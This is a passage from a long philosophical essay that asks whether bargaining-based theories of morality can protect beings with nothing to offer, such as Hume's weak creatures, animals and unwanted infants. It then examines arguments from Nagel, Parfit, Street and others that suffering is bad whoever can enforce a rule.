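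Gauthier does not state Principle P and would surely reject it, but he then has to explain why his imagined bargain binds people when Ed's does not. Many other bargains are possible. The parties might know who they are, or they might not, as in Rawls's theory. They might start from the Lockean proviso or from whatever they have managed to seize. They might use everything they know now or only what they knew at some earlier time, and the bargain might or might not include animals. These choices lead to very different rules, and a self-interested person will want to know why he should keep to the bargain that requires the greatest sacrifice from him. Defenders of *updateless choice*, who recommend acting on the policy that was best before one learned one's actual situation, also have to say how far back to go. But they go back to a point of view the agent might once have had, whereas nobody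 has ever been in the position of Gauthier's bargainers.

Gauthier considered a version of this objection in 2013. He replied that although people cannot meet to settle the terms of their society, living by the terms they would have accepted brings it as close as possible to being a voluntary association. This is an attractive reason for anyone who wants to live with others on terms they could accept. It may also favour Gauthier's bargain over Ed's, since tearing out one's hair brings nobody closer to a voluntary association. But a pure maximiser may not want to live in one, or may value it less than what he could gain by cheating. The reply relies on a liberal ideal, although Gauthier had promised to rely only on each person's own ends.

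In the same year, Gauthier also changed his account of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he stopped treating the parties as maximisers, even constrained ones, and described them as rational cooperators. They look for outcomes in which no party could do better without another doing worse. Among these, they choose the one that makes the smallest share of possible gain received by any party as large as it can be. Gauthier says this adds no motive beyond self-interest. But a master who gets 6 from slavery can still ask why he should be rational in this sense, when he gets more by being rational in the older sense.

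A more modest defence appeals to what people gain in practice. Carlsmith notes that people who can recognise one another as cooperators save a lot of trouble by going straight to reasonably fair terms, without haggling, threats or guarantees. Even egoists therefore have a reason to act as if they had already bargained, as long as they expect others to do the same and to imagine roughly the same terms. If one shepherd imagines a bargain that divides the valley equally and the other imagines one that divides it by flock size, they will fight over the grass. An existing custom can give them a shared idea of the terms. Each then has a reason to follow the custom because the other does, as in Hume's account of property, but that reason would be just as good if it had begun in plunder.

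## What the bargain gives to those with nothing to offer

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines a species that lives among human beings and can reason, but is too weak in body and mind ever to resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thinks the "laws of humanity" would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice and the creatures could have no rights or property. If a man wanted a creature's blanket, the creature would have to hand it over, and only the man's kindness could stop him from demanding it.

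Hume concludes this because he thinks justice exists only where it is useful. Rules about property and promises let people of roughly equal power live together without constant fighting, but nobody needs such rules to live safely among creatures that cannot fight. On his account, justice spreads from the family to a society of several families, and then to separate societies that trade, as people find it useful to deal with one another. The weak creatures would stay outside however far justice spread, because people can already take whatever they want from them. *Hume on Resentment* points out that these creatures can reason well enough to obey, to give up their possessions and to resent their inferior status, although they are not parties to the conventions of justice and do not benefit from them.

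Hume says this is plainly the position of animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves equally superior to Indians and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". In many nations, he says, men have reduced women to something like slavery, but he thinks women can commonly break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion, and so gain a share of the rights. The example of the Europeans is awkward for him because he relies on humanity to protect those whom justice leaves out, and the Europeans abandoned both.

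*Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac 2015) argues that humanity in Hume's sense protects the powerless too weakly. People can sympathize with any creature that feels, but they usually act only for those close to them. Hume gives no grounds for calling someone vicious if he fails to help those outside his own circle. People can also easily assume that a distant sufferer has somebody nearer to turn to, when often the people nearby are the ones doing the harm. Apart from a few duties, such as a father's duty to care for his children, people admire humanity in others but do not demand it.

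Still, on Hume's view a person who torments a weak creature does something wrong, even if it is not unjust, because it breaks the laws of humanity. Gauthier's theory has no such laws. In *Morals by Agreement* he accepts that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. They fall outside because the others would not gain from an agreement with them, not because they cannot sign one. Eggers, in *Applied ethics: A challenge to contractarianism*, calls the idea that signing matters a misunderstanding, since modern contractarians treat the agreement as purely hypothetical. The weak man on the farm could read and sign a contract, but he is still left out because nobody would gain from making one with him.

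### Big and Little

Joe Carlsmith illustrates the problem with two men called Big and Little. Each can either make one happy day for himself or give the other man two. Each gets one day if both act for themselves and two if both give, so they have the same reason to make a deal as the shepherds did. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, he will burn Little, because three days is more than the two he would get from the deal. The Lockean proviso does not help Little, because it applies only between people who mean to cooperate.

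Little can also make an offer that Carlsmith does not consider. He can give Big two happy days while Big makes a third for himself. Big then gets 3, the same as from the fire, and Little gets no happy days but stays alive. Big would do better to keep Little as a servant if the fire were worth 2.5, but if it were worth 3.1, nothing Little could offer would save him.

Carlsmith also describes a Little who can give only 1.1 happy days, and says that Big would burn him for 1.2. Servitude would save this Little too, because Big would get 2.1 happy days from it. But it would not save a Little who can give nothing. Without the fire, Big would get only the one happy day he can make for himself, so he will burn Little for anything more than that. Big does not count Little's agony in any of these comparisons.

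A contractarian could accept this result. *David Gauthiers kontraktualistische Moralbegründung*, a critique of Gauthier's theory, finds similarly unwelcome results about slave societies and animals, and concludes that contractarians can't avoid all of them. But it also argues that such results don't refute contractarianism, and that whether to accept them depends on whether practical reason is only a matter of serving one's own ends and on how morality is related to practical reason. That is fair, since an unpleasant theory can be true. But a contractarian who accepts the result has to accept it for every powerless being, including a child whom nobody wants, so it is worth first asking whether anything in the actual world would give the strong a reason to spare them.

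### A hundred men ranked by strength

Most strong people know somebody stronger, so they might accept a general ban on harm to protect themselves. Scott Alexander examines this possibility in *Cooperation Un-Veiled*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a society of a hundred men, numbered from weakest to strongest, who meet in random pairs. The stronger man can always overpower the weaker one at no risk to himself. A god enforces any agreement the men make but otherwise leaves them alone.

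Suppose that at every meeting the stronger man gains 1 by harming the weaker, who loses c. Man k is the stronger in about k meetings out of 100 and the weaker in the other 100 − k. Without a ban, he gains k and loses (100 − k)c. He therefore favours a ban that binds everybody when

c > k/(100 − k)

| Man | Times he harms someone, per 100 meetings | Times someone harms him | He favours a ban if c is more than |
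|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 75 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 75 | 75 | 25 | 3 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | No value is high enough |

When the victim of a theft loses exactly what the thief gains, men 1 to 49 want to ban it and man 50 is indifferent. The more the victim loses relative to what the attacker gains, the more men want a ban. If the attacker gains 1 and the victim loses 100, every man but the strongest wants one. Even man 99 would lose overall from a hundred meetings, because he would gain 99 from weaker men but lose 100 when he met the one man stronger than him.

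If each person were bound by the bans they favour, the strongest would have to give up only the most wasteful cruelties, while the weakest would have to give up nearly everything. Alexander finds it repugnant to hold the weak to a higher standard. But he also sees some merit in the arrangement, because the rich would have to give to charity whenever a gift helped the poor a hundred times as much as it cost the giver.

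But the men will not sign even the most popular ban. Man 100 refuses because nobody can harm him. Man 99 refuses because he wanted protection from man 100, who has not signed, so he would give up 99 and get nothing in return. Man 98 then refuses for the same reason, since nobody who can harm him has signed, and so on down to man 2. Man 1 has nobody to harm, so his signature makes no difference. In any group of signers, the strongest gives something up and gets no protection from the rest, so he does better to leave. It does not help if each man promises to sign if everybody above him does, because man 100 has no reason to sign first.

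Alexander calls this a stupid result and compares it to the puzzle about partners who know which of their dealings will be the last. He suspects that ideally rational people would find a way round it, but he does not know how. The assumptions are also unrealistic, because strong men in real life depend on other people, have to sleep, and sometimes lose.

### Boycotts, alliances and luck

Suppose the other men refuse to trade with anyone who has not signed. Man 100 will sign if he would lose more from the end of that trade than the 100 he gains from harming people in a hundred meetings. Once he signs, man 99 has a reason to sign too, and so does each weaker man in turn. If the victim of an act loses 100, the boycott has to persuade only one man. If the victim loses 9, it has to persuade ten, and for simple theft it has to persuade the strongest fifty. Such sanctions should therefore stop wasteful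 cruelty much more easily than theft. But a boycott works only if the people who carry it out have something man 100 wants. Someone with nothing to trade adds nothing to the pressure, and the others could get the pact they need without including him.

Alliances also give the strong something to fear. If man k has strength k and allies can combine their strengths, men 50 and 51 can beat man 100. Alexander notes that kings behave better when their subjects might overthrow them, and that some countries have introduced social welfare to keep the poor from revolting. But strong men can form alliances too. Men 71 to 100 have a combined strength of 2,565, against 2,485 for the other seventy, so thirty men could rule the rest. Nobody can be sure of being on the winning side, which may make everyone more willing to accept limits on what the winners can do, but a man with no strength can't help either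 side win.

Alexander also suggests making fights uncertain, so that a man's chance of winning is his own strength divided by the combined strength of both fighters. Man 100 then loses about 31 per cent of the time. He will favour a ban that covers everybody if the harm from losing is more than about 2.3 times the benefit from winning, so all hundred men can agree to ban the act whose harm to the victim is 100.

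He may still not want to include everyone if he can choose. A truce with a particular man benefits the stronger party only if

c > (stronger man's strength)/(weaker man's strength)

With man 50 this ratio is 2, and man 100 gains a great deal from a truce. With man 1 it is 100, so when c is also 100, a truce leaves man 100 no better or worse off. He would rather go on harming anybody weaker than man 1. If the other man has no strength at all, man 100 gains nothing from a truce with him, however large c is. Uncertainty therefore protects weak people who might get lucky, but it doesn't protect Hume's creatures, because they never get lucky.

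### Paying to be left alone

The hundred men could also use money. Man 100 gains 1 by harming man 99, who loses 100, so both would be better off if man 99 paid him 2 to stop. Alexander develops this idea in *The Invisible Nation*, on Slate Star Codex, with the example of a school where Jocks bully Nerds. The Jocks aren't afraid of being bullied and don't care if the Nerds shun them. But if the Nerds can repair computers, and the Jocks would rather have working computers than victims, the two groups can make a deal. Nerds who can't repair computers can pay cash instead.

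Paying tribute could encourage more people to become bullies. Alexander avoids this by setting his example in an "Economists' Paradise", where people solve every coordination problem and keep every agreement. Jocks there charge only what bullying was worth to them, so nobody profits from threatening it. If bullying is worth 1 to a Jock and does 100 worth of harm to a Nerd, the Nerd pays 1, not the 50.5 of the Nash solution.

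Hume's creatures have a further difficulty, because the strong need not accept as payment what they can take. The weak must have something that the strong cannot get by force, such as careful work. A repairman can do a bad job for someone who bullies him, but a hen cannot choose to lay worse eggs. Tribute therefore protects people who have a skill or money in a safe place, even if nobody loves them, but not people who have neither. Alexander grants that bullying may continue if the Nerds own nothing, or need everything they own for more urgent purposes. To protect them, he turns from bargains between parties who know who they are to agreements that people might make before they know which group they will belong to.

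### Protectors and degrees of moral standing

A person with nothing to offer may have friends who can bargain for him. Suppose the weak man on the farm had an aunt who would pay up to 5 to spare him an evening of torment. If the torment is worth 1 to the strong man, he and the aunt can agree on a price. But what she will pay depends on how much she cares, and not directly on how much her nephew suffers. If she would pay only 0.5, the torment continues, whether his suffering amounts to 10 or 1,000. On this account the strong man wrongs the aunt rather than the nephew, much as he would by breaking her vase.

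Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, thinks contractarians can account for duties to beings with nothing to offer. He uses the philosopher Christopher Morris's distinction between primary and secondary moral standing. People have primary standing because they can agree to restrain themselves in return for restraint from others. They can then agree to give secondary standing to beings that cannot do this, such as infants and some animals. Once they have, they owe consideration to the infant or animal itself, not just to its parents or owner.

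The degree of secondary standing can vary with how many people owe the being consideration, which of its interests they have to consider, and how much it takes to outweigh those interests. A rule about dogs might bind everyone in a country, forbid torturing dogs but not killing them painlessly, and allow exceptions when a human life is at risk. Cohen expects the parties to favour human beings and to discount the welfare of some or all animals. The terms can also change as the parties and their circumstances change.

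A rule of this kind can protect more beings than an aunt can, because it can cover a whole species. Perhaps nobody loves a particular stray dog, but enough people love other dogs, and they may find it simpler to protect all dogs. A species with too few advocates may still go unprotected. Cohen gives the example of the Gila monster, a venomous lizard. If its advocates have too little bargaining power, people may owe it nothing directly, and anyone who tortures one wrongs other human beings at most. The lizard's saliva contains compounds useful for treating diabetes, so the parties might still forbid people to destroy Gila monsters for no reason. But that rule would exist to protect the supply of medicine, and it would no longer serve that purpose once chemists could make the compounds themselves.

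### Cruelty as a sign of bad character

In *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers argues that all human beings have moral standing and no animals do, although he accepts that most animals can suffer. His contractualism draws on both Rawls and Scanlon, but he does not let the parties rely on moral beliefs they already hold, which brings him closer to the bargaining view.

Infants and senile people cannot assess rules, so they take no part in the agreement. But people love their children and aged parents about as deeply as they love anything. If the state could use infants in painful experiments as long as it compensated the families, many parents would resist with violence. The parties to the agreement want a stable society, so Carruthers concludes that they should give moral standing to every human being.

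Some societies have allowed mothers to abandon a deformed baby or the smaller of two twins, and some Inuit groups reportedly left old people to die in the snow. These societies did not fall apart. Carruthers answers that they relied on traditional beliefs which would not survive modern criticism. He adds that they lived close to starvation, so letting someone die need not mean that the person had no standing. This may explain what people did in desperate times, but the appeal to parents' love still does not cover a baby whom nobody wants. A defender could add that parents know they may die young and leave a child with no one to love it, so they would want a rule that protects children whether or not anyone is left to care about them.

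Carruthers thinks attachment to pets is weaker than this and not universal, so it gives them only the protection that property has. He still agrees that torturing a cat is wrong, and he looks for an explanation that gives the cat no standing. He imagines a woman called Astrid who leaves Earth for ever in a rocket with a cat and no radio. Out of boredom, she uses the cat as a dartboard. No animal lover will ever find out, so upsetting other people can't be what makes the act wrong.

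Carruthers's explanation is that the act shows Astrid to be cruel. People often have no time to reason and must act on habit and feeling, so the parties would agree to cultivate kindness and to judge acts partly by the character they reveal. Cruelty is a vice because cruel people are likely to hurt other people. Carruthers reports that an officer of the RSPCA, a British animal charity, told him the charity had a great deal of evidence that people who are cruel to animals are often cruel to human beings too. A kind person will still help an injured cat for the cat's sake, without thinking about her own character.

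Astrid's cat can benefit from this argument without having money or friends, which is an advantage over tribute and protectors, but the benefit depends on the culture the cat lives in. Carruthers thinks that cruelty to animals and cruelty to people go together in the West because Westerners treat pets as members of the family and use animals to teach children about kindness. Where people do neither, someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the taste of the meat may not be showing cruelty, and on this account he does nothing wrong, even though the dog suffers as much as it would in the West.

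The argument also seems backwards, since people see Astrid's dart game as a sign of cruelty because they already think it matters what happens to the cat. If psychologists discovered that tormenting animals made people gentler with one another, Carruthers's reasoning would count in favour of the practice, but most people would just think that the gentleness had been achieved in a terrible way. His argument could also help animals more than he suggests. If factory farming made people callous towards one another, for example, the parties would have a reason to forbid it.

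### Norms that nobody has to pay for

The powerless may also benefit from existing norms. Bostrom asks whether his account comes too close to saying that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. He replies that norms protecting the weak can arise in several ways. One elite faction might have promised the wider population something in return for help against another. People with altruistic feelings might have supported such norms, or older norms might have developed in ways nobody planned. People who care about the weak can help with their own money and also use their influence to change the norms.

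The bargain might produce norms that require people to help those in need, or even to count everyone's welfare equally. Bostrom suggests that the pleasure and pain of beings who had no part in making the norms could come to matter in this way. People might generalize from their own case and adopt a universal rule, or they might feel a broad compassion that began as an instinct to look after the young. A norm that counted everyone's welfare would cover an animal that nobody loved and had nothing to give.

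This plausibly explains why many powerless beings have some protection, but it makes that protection a matter of luck. A norm against cruelty may last for centuries because people enjoy condemning cruel neighbours, or it may disappear when cruelty becomes profitable, and the victims have no influence over which happens. Even a secure norm gives little protection on a farm that nobody visits, unless the strong man believes in it himself.

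Bostrom also considers what would have been true if people had adopted the norm "might makes right" instead. His account seems to imply that they could then have treated the powerless however they liked without doing wrong. He replies that this may be false, because the word "wrong" may have a fixed reference. If English speakers had come to use "square" for circles, wheels would still have been round. Similarly, people in the other society might say something true in their own language by saying "might makes right", but they would not mean what we mean by "right", and what we call wrong would still be wrong there.

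The argument lets a bargaining theorist condemn that society without contradicting himself, but it does not give anyone there a reason to stop, and Bostrom wonders what difference it makes. It also has an unwelcome consequence for beings whom our own norms neglect. If our norms fix what "wrong" means and give no weight to lobsters' pain, then boiling lobsters alive is not wrong anywhere, even in a society whose members all condemn it. Bostrom can avoid this by letting some higher morality correct our norms, but then the protection comes from that higher morality.

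### A contract for only part of morality

Scanlon avoids many of these difficulties by saying that his contract covers only part of morality. The reasons not to torture a deer for fun can come from another part, which does not depend on what anyone could reasonably reject. That part can protect any creature able to suffer, including one with no skills, friends or norm in its favour. Hume does something similar when he adds the laws of humanity to the rules of justice.

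Gauthier cannot follow them, because sparing the deer may not serve anybody's ends. Harman cannot either, as long as he holds that *all* of morality comes from tacit bargaining. Either could retreat to the smaller claim that bargaining explains property, promises and the duties of neighbours to one another. That claim is more plausible, but it does not imply that the strong man on the farm does nothing wrong.

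A theorist who divides morality in this way also has to say what happens when the parts conflict. Suppose two landowners agree to trap deer in a way that kills them slowly, because this saves them both money. Both keep the agreement, and neither has a complaint against the other. If the deer's suffering can make the trapping wrong anyway, a fair bargain does not settle what the landowners may do. If it cannot, the deer are safe only as long as nobody gains by hurting them.

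## The case that suffering is bad whoever can enforce a rule

Two landowners may agree to trap deer in a way that kills them slowly. Many people would call the trapping wrong whatever the landowners had agreed, because of what it does to the deer. Their argument has three steps:

1. Severe pain is bad for whoever feels it.
2. How bad it is does not depend on who the sufferer is, what she owns or whom she could hurt.
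3. So anyone who could prevent it has a reason to prevent it.

If the argument works, severe pain is *primitively bad*, meaning that it is bad in itself and not because of any agreement, rule or other party's preference.

A bargaining theorist can accept the first two steps and reject the third, which does not follow from them by logic alone. Losing a chess final is equally bad for whoever loses, but it does not follow that the loser's opponent has a reason to prevent the loss. Someone who thinks pain is primitively bad has to explain how pain differs from losing a final.

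### The burn ward

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the best-known explanation in *The Limits of Objectivity*, lectures from 1979 that appear in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024). He distinguishes two kinds of reason. An *agent-relative* reason refers back to the person who has it. For example, if an event would benefit Jones and harm Smith, self-interest gives Jones an agent-relative reason to want it and Smith one to want it not to happen. An *agent-neutral* reason doesn't refer to the person who has it. If the fact that an act would reduce the wretchedness in the world is a reason for anyone to do it, that reason is agent-neutral.

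Pain might not be bad at all, might be bad only for the person who feels it, or might be, in Nagel's phrase, "bad period". Nagel dismisses the first view because it implies that nobody has a reason to keep his hand off a hot stove. The second is the contractarian's view, and Nagel thinks it has a peculiar consequence. A man with a headache would have a reason to take an aspirin, but from outside there would be no reason for him to have the aspirin. Everybody would be pursuing things that had value only to themselves.

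Nagel then imagines several people in hospital with severe burns. One patient understands how his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and how his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour one too. But the patient asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller. Nagel calls this question crazy and answers that pain is awful, and that the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the patient's own.

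Nagel goes further in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). A person in pain can want it to stop without thinking of it as hers. Even if she had lost all idea of herself as distinct from other people, she could still feel how bad it was. So if she later considers the pain from outside, she has no reason to conclude that it was bad only for her. Pain differs in this way from losing a chess final, because nobody can mind losing a final without the idea of herself as one of the players.

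Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, replies that equally awful pains may only give each sufferer an equally good reason to end his own. To conclude that everyone has a reason to end them all, Nagel has to assume that the awfulness is itself agent-neutral, and Carlson thinks he never supports that assumption. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examines several of Nagel's arguments for this conclusion, including one based on how pain seems to someone who is not thinking of it as her own. The weakness of that argument is that pain could be bad only relative to the sufferer even if she does not notice the relation. A driver can likewise see that a turning is on the left without thinking about herself, though it is on the left only relative to her.

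Nagel admits that nothing about pain logically entails that it is bad for everyone, but he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who deny that it is. People who feel a burn desperately want to be rid of it, and nobody has to teach them to. Once we allow that there could be agent-neutral reasons, he argues, the natural conclusion is that burns are simply bad. Hume described a man who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Nagel grants that this man does not contradict himself but thinks him unreasonable.

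This should carry some weight with anyone who has not already decided that all reasons come from the agent's own ends. A strict contractarian has decided that, so the burn ward example will not persuade him. Christine Korsgaard rejects the choice between the two kinds of reason and argues that values are intersubjective, arising from the relations between people. Her account fits two patients in neighbouring beds, but it would need further argument to explain what relation a landowner has to a deer.

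The first step is also disputed. Hookom argues in *But What Kind of Badness?* that some particular pains, such as grief, are not bad in themselves. A widow may well not want to be numb at her husband's funeral. But Nagel limits his claim to pains that do not depend on activities or desires whose own value is open to question. That includes the pain of a burn but probably not grief, so the example need not refute his argument, though the argument then covers less of what people call suffering.

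### Agony that somebody does not mind in advance

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit attacks *subjectivism*, the view that all of a person's reasons come from his desires. This assumption is what makes the contractarian so hard to persuade. Parfit imagines someone who does not care about agony he will suffer later. As Edward sets out the argument, this person has a reason to avoid the agony, but subjectivism implies that he has none, so subjectivism is false. Parfit thinks the reason comes from what agony is like.

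Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, accepts that the man has a reason to avoid the agony but still defends subjectivism. A subjectivist can point out that agony normally includes a desperate wish for it to stop, and add that a person's future wish may give him a reason now. If so, a man who feels calm about next month's drilling still has a reason to ask the dentist for an injection.

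This is a good reply, but it is awkward for a contractarian because it allows that a desire someone will have later can give him a reason now, even if he does not care that he will have it. A critic can then fairly ask why another person's desire can never do the same. The contractarian will answer that the man in the dentist's chair next month will be the same person, while the patient in the next bed is someone else.

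Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, doubts that identity matters this much. He once thought self-interest was as rational a basis for action as the general happiness, but is now less sure. He imagines two distant planets. The inhabitants of one throw away value for no reason, while those of the other are entirely unselfish and do not care who gets a benefit. He finds the first group's rationality more doubtful. He also now finds it more plausible that there is no lasting self, only a series of experiences. If so, it is hard to make sense of something being bad only *for* someone, but a world with more suffering could still be worse.

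Crisp concedes that an egoist could accept a thinner view of the self and still care only about his own series of experiences. So the argument does not refute egoism, but it makes the line between my future pain and your present pain seem a less obvious place to stop caring.

### What introspection can show

Neil Sinhababu tries to support the first step without relying on intuitions about reasons. People have disagreed throughout history about basic questions such as whether genocide is permissible. They cannot all be right, so most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. But *phenomenal introspection*, looking inward at an experience to see what it is like, is reliable. Through it, for instance, a listener can learn that a sound has a certain volume. According to *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, people can also learn through it that pleasure is good, and since the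 other sources of moral belief are unreliable, pleasure is probably the only good thing. By the same reasoning, pain would be the only bad thing. Rachels (1998) claims more cautiously that a severely painful experience gives its subject evidence that it is bad in some way.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that knowing what a pain is like is different from knowing that it is bad. Carlsmith makes a similar objection to people who think badness is something over and above the feeling. Even if they are directly acquainted with the feeling, this does not acquaint them with its badness.

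Sinhababu's later paper, *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, answers that pleasure and goodness are the same thing. If so, anyone who is aware of one is aware of the other. But it seems that introspection can't establish that they are the same. For example, a woman can attend to her headache all afternoon without learning whether its throbbing is the same thing as something everyone has a reason to prevent.

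A person can also introspect only her own pain, so she has to generalize to reach a conclusion about other creatures. Nagel recommends doing so in *Mind and Cosmos*. He thinks a person can start from the evident badness of her own suffering and come to see that making another creature suffer counts against an act. That inference is sensible, but it requires more than introspection. The third step therefore has to rest on Sinhababu's separate argument from the universality of morality, or on something like it, rather than on the reliability of introspection.

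### A complicated mistake about one's own interests

The bargaining view often condemns cruelty too, but some critics object to its explanation of why cruelty is wrong. Carlsmith imagines an egoist who is bored one night, finds a homeless man asleep in an alley, beats him up for fun and gets away with it. Suppose the homeless man has enough to offer to be a party to Gauthier's bargain. The bargaining view can then condemn the beating for breaking the bargain's terms, but these critics object that this isn't why it was wrong.

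On Gauthier's theory, the homeless man would have insisted on a rule against beating him. The egoist would have done better under an agreement with that rule than under no agreement, and other people would have shut him out if they had known he would break it. So the egoist has indirectly failed to look after himself. Carlsmith compares this to ordering the wrong dish in a restaurant or saving too little for retirement. On this account, the homeless man's injuries are relevant only because they help to explain what the egoist loses.

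People react differently to the beating than to other mistakes of that kind. A man who refuses chemotherapy and goes to a homeopath may harm his own interests far more, but his friends will plead with him rather than condemn him. If the egoist ever feels guilty, he will presumably think about the man on the ground rather than the benefits of cooperation.

Carlsmith also considers a machine that is not conscious but has useful things to trade. It was built to "prefer" that nobody carry gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. If an egoist benefits from cooperating with the machine, he has the same kind of reason to keep gummy bears out of that patch as he has not to beat the homeless man, even though only the man can be hurt.

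Carlsmith used to think this objection nearly decisive, and now thinks it less so. Gauthier's theory allows people to care about the homeless man, and anyone who does has a direct reason to leave him alone. Gauthier wants to find a reason for the person who doesn't care, which a subjectivist who identifies morality with caring cannot offer. Gauthier also expects people who do well out of cooperation to become fond of one another, as members of an orchestra might, so self-interested calculation may matter only at the beginning.

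These replies show that a contractarian can be kind, and for the right reasons, but they do not change the theory's account of why hurting the homeless man is wrong. On that account, if the egoist had stood to gain less from the bargain, he would have made a smaller mistake, or none, even though the man's ribs would have been just as broken. A contractarian may answer that only what he gains from the bargain could give an indifferent man a reason. That answer would be strong if the third step of the argument were false, but it does not help show that the step is false.

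### Bostrom's village elder

Bostrom offers an explanation of why suffering seems bad that doesn't make its badness a moral axiom. He accepts that it is especially hard to deny that one's own suffering is bad. He compares the mind to a tribe and the conscious self to its elder. The elder is not physically strong, and the others obey him only because they have come to trust his judgment. They ask him for resources and propose plans, and he can overrule them for a time, but if he displeases powerful members for too long, they will depose him or force him to change.

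In the mind, this pressure takes the form of pleasure and pain. A runner can put up with burning lungs for a medal. But a self that kept choosing pain for nothing in return would eventually lose control or learn to choose differently. Selves therefore come to treat pleasure and suffering as things that matter.

Because people with such selves make a society's norms, the norms tend to accommodate their need to avoid suffering, and can do so without mentioning it. A norm that protects personal freedom may work nearly as well as one that mentions suffering, because free people will avoid pain on their own. Norms can also go wrong, for instance if people praise self-denial because praising it looks noble. Many people then have a strong desire that the norms frustrate, which Bostrom compares to potential energy that a reformer may find a way to release. People would probably call the resulting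 change moral progress.

This account fits the bargaining view because it derives the moral importance of suffering from the needs of those who help make the norms. But it explains my concern for my own suffering much better than my concern for anyone else's, because only my own pain puts pressure on my elder. To explain concern for others' suffering, Bostrom has to add compassion and a habit of generalizing.

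But the account does not show that suffering merely *seems* bad. Bostrom mentions that some people might have wills strong enough to defy pain permanently. Suppose such a man is in agony all day and never lets it affect his choices. Most people would think he was in a terrible state, which suggests that the badness of pain is more than its influence on decisions. Bostrom could reply that they are only imagining themselves in his place, with their own weaker wills. That is hard to rule out, so the question becomes whether a belief's origin can discredit it.

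### Evolution and the hatred of pain

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that the origin of our values creates a serious problem for *realists*, who hold that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Natural selection has strongly influenced those attitudes. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or thought they should attack their own young, left few descendants. Realists have to explain how this history relates to the independent truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, it would be an astonishing coincidence for evolution to have led us to the right values. If realists reply that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth, they are offering a scientific hypothesis, and a better one is that such attitudes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce whether or not they were true.

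Realists often give pain as the exception, so Street asks them what they mean by "pain". She considers only whether pain gives the sufferer herself a reason to stop it, because she thinks realism is most plausible there.

Suppose a sensation can be a pain even if the person who has it does not mind it. A patient with a broken leg might then take medicine that makes him enjoy the sensation. He should let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it is implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it. Evolution can also explain why most creatures dislike the feeling of their bones breaking, so Street's original dilemma returns.

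Now suppose that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively dislikes it. This makes it much more plausible that pain is always bad. But the badness then depends on the dislike, which is an evaluative attitude, so Street concludes that the realist has given up realism.

A realist can accept most of this without much loss. When Nagel calls a burn bad, he means the whole experience, including how much the patient hates it. He only has to deny that its badness depends on what anyone *judges* about it. This is enough to save the first two steps against the bargaining view, because the weak man's own hatred of being hurt makes his pain bad, even if he has no power and no agreement with anyone. The third step remains in danger because, on Street's view, whether the strong man has a reason to stop depends on his own attitudes, or on what they would be if he had made them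 fit together.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) tried to use evolution to argue for utilitarianism. They defend Henry Sidgwick's principle that each person must give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, unless the other person's good is smaller or less certain. Natural selection would not have favoured this belief, since it leads people to spend time and food on strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that people discovered it by reasoning. In their view, the ability to reason helped our ancestors survive by solving other problems, and then let them recognize some truths that did not help them survive. By contrast, we would expect evolution to produce a preference for oneself and one's relatives whether or not that preference was justified.

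Kahane replies that this argument, if it works, discredits too much. Under Sidgwick's principle, everyone's good counts equally, but the principle doesn't specify what anyone's good is. If evolution discredits the belief that parents may favour their children, it must also discredit the belief that pain is bad, which is perhaps the easiest belief to explain by evolution. The views of well-being most likely to survive the argument would be odd, such as the view that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. A utilitarian might insist that pain is still obviously bad on reflection, but many parents find it just as obvious that they may favour their children.

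Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, argues that evolution does not explain the belief that pain is bad. Believing that pain is bad would not help a creature that already hates pain avoid injury any better, so the important question is where the hatred came from. Street assumes that injuries hurt and that evolution removed the creatures that did not mind the pain. Bramble suggests that injuries may not have hurt at first. If the earliest creatures already hated pain, those that happened by mutation to feel it when injured would have avoided injury and left more descendants. Evolution would then explain why injuries hurt but not why creatures hate pain, and a realist could say that they hate it because it is bad.

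This is ingenious, but it is a guess about creatures that nobody can examine. Bramble finds it implausible that pain and the hatred of it evolved together, because any feeling could then have served as the thing we hate, yet pain seems to deserve hatred by its nature. But Street mentions patients who report, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. This suggests that much of what seems to belong to the nature of pain is the dislike itself. If dislike is part of pain, then every creature in pain dislikes it, and the badness of pain need not have caused that dislike.

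Realists have a simpler defence. As Kahane stresses, an evolutionary explanation can remove someone's justification for a belief, but it cannot show that the belief is false. And if pain is bad, evolution has given us a true belief about pain, even though it selected for survival and not for truth. Kahane discusses Knut Skarsaune's version of this argument. The argument assumes that pain is bad, which is what Street questions. But people also cannot show that their eyesight is reliable without trusting some of what they see.

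Kahane objects that parents can also use this defence to justify favouring their own children. This is a problem for de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who wanted to discredit partiality, but not for someone who claims only that the weak man's torment is bad, because a person can favour their own children and still think that a stranger's agony matters.

### Bad states, duties and people who don't care

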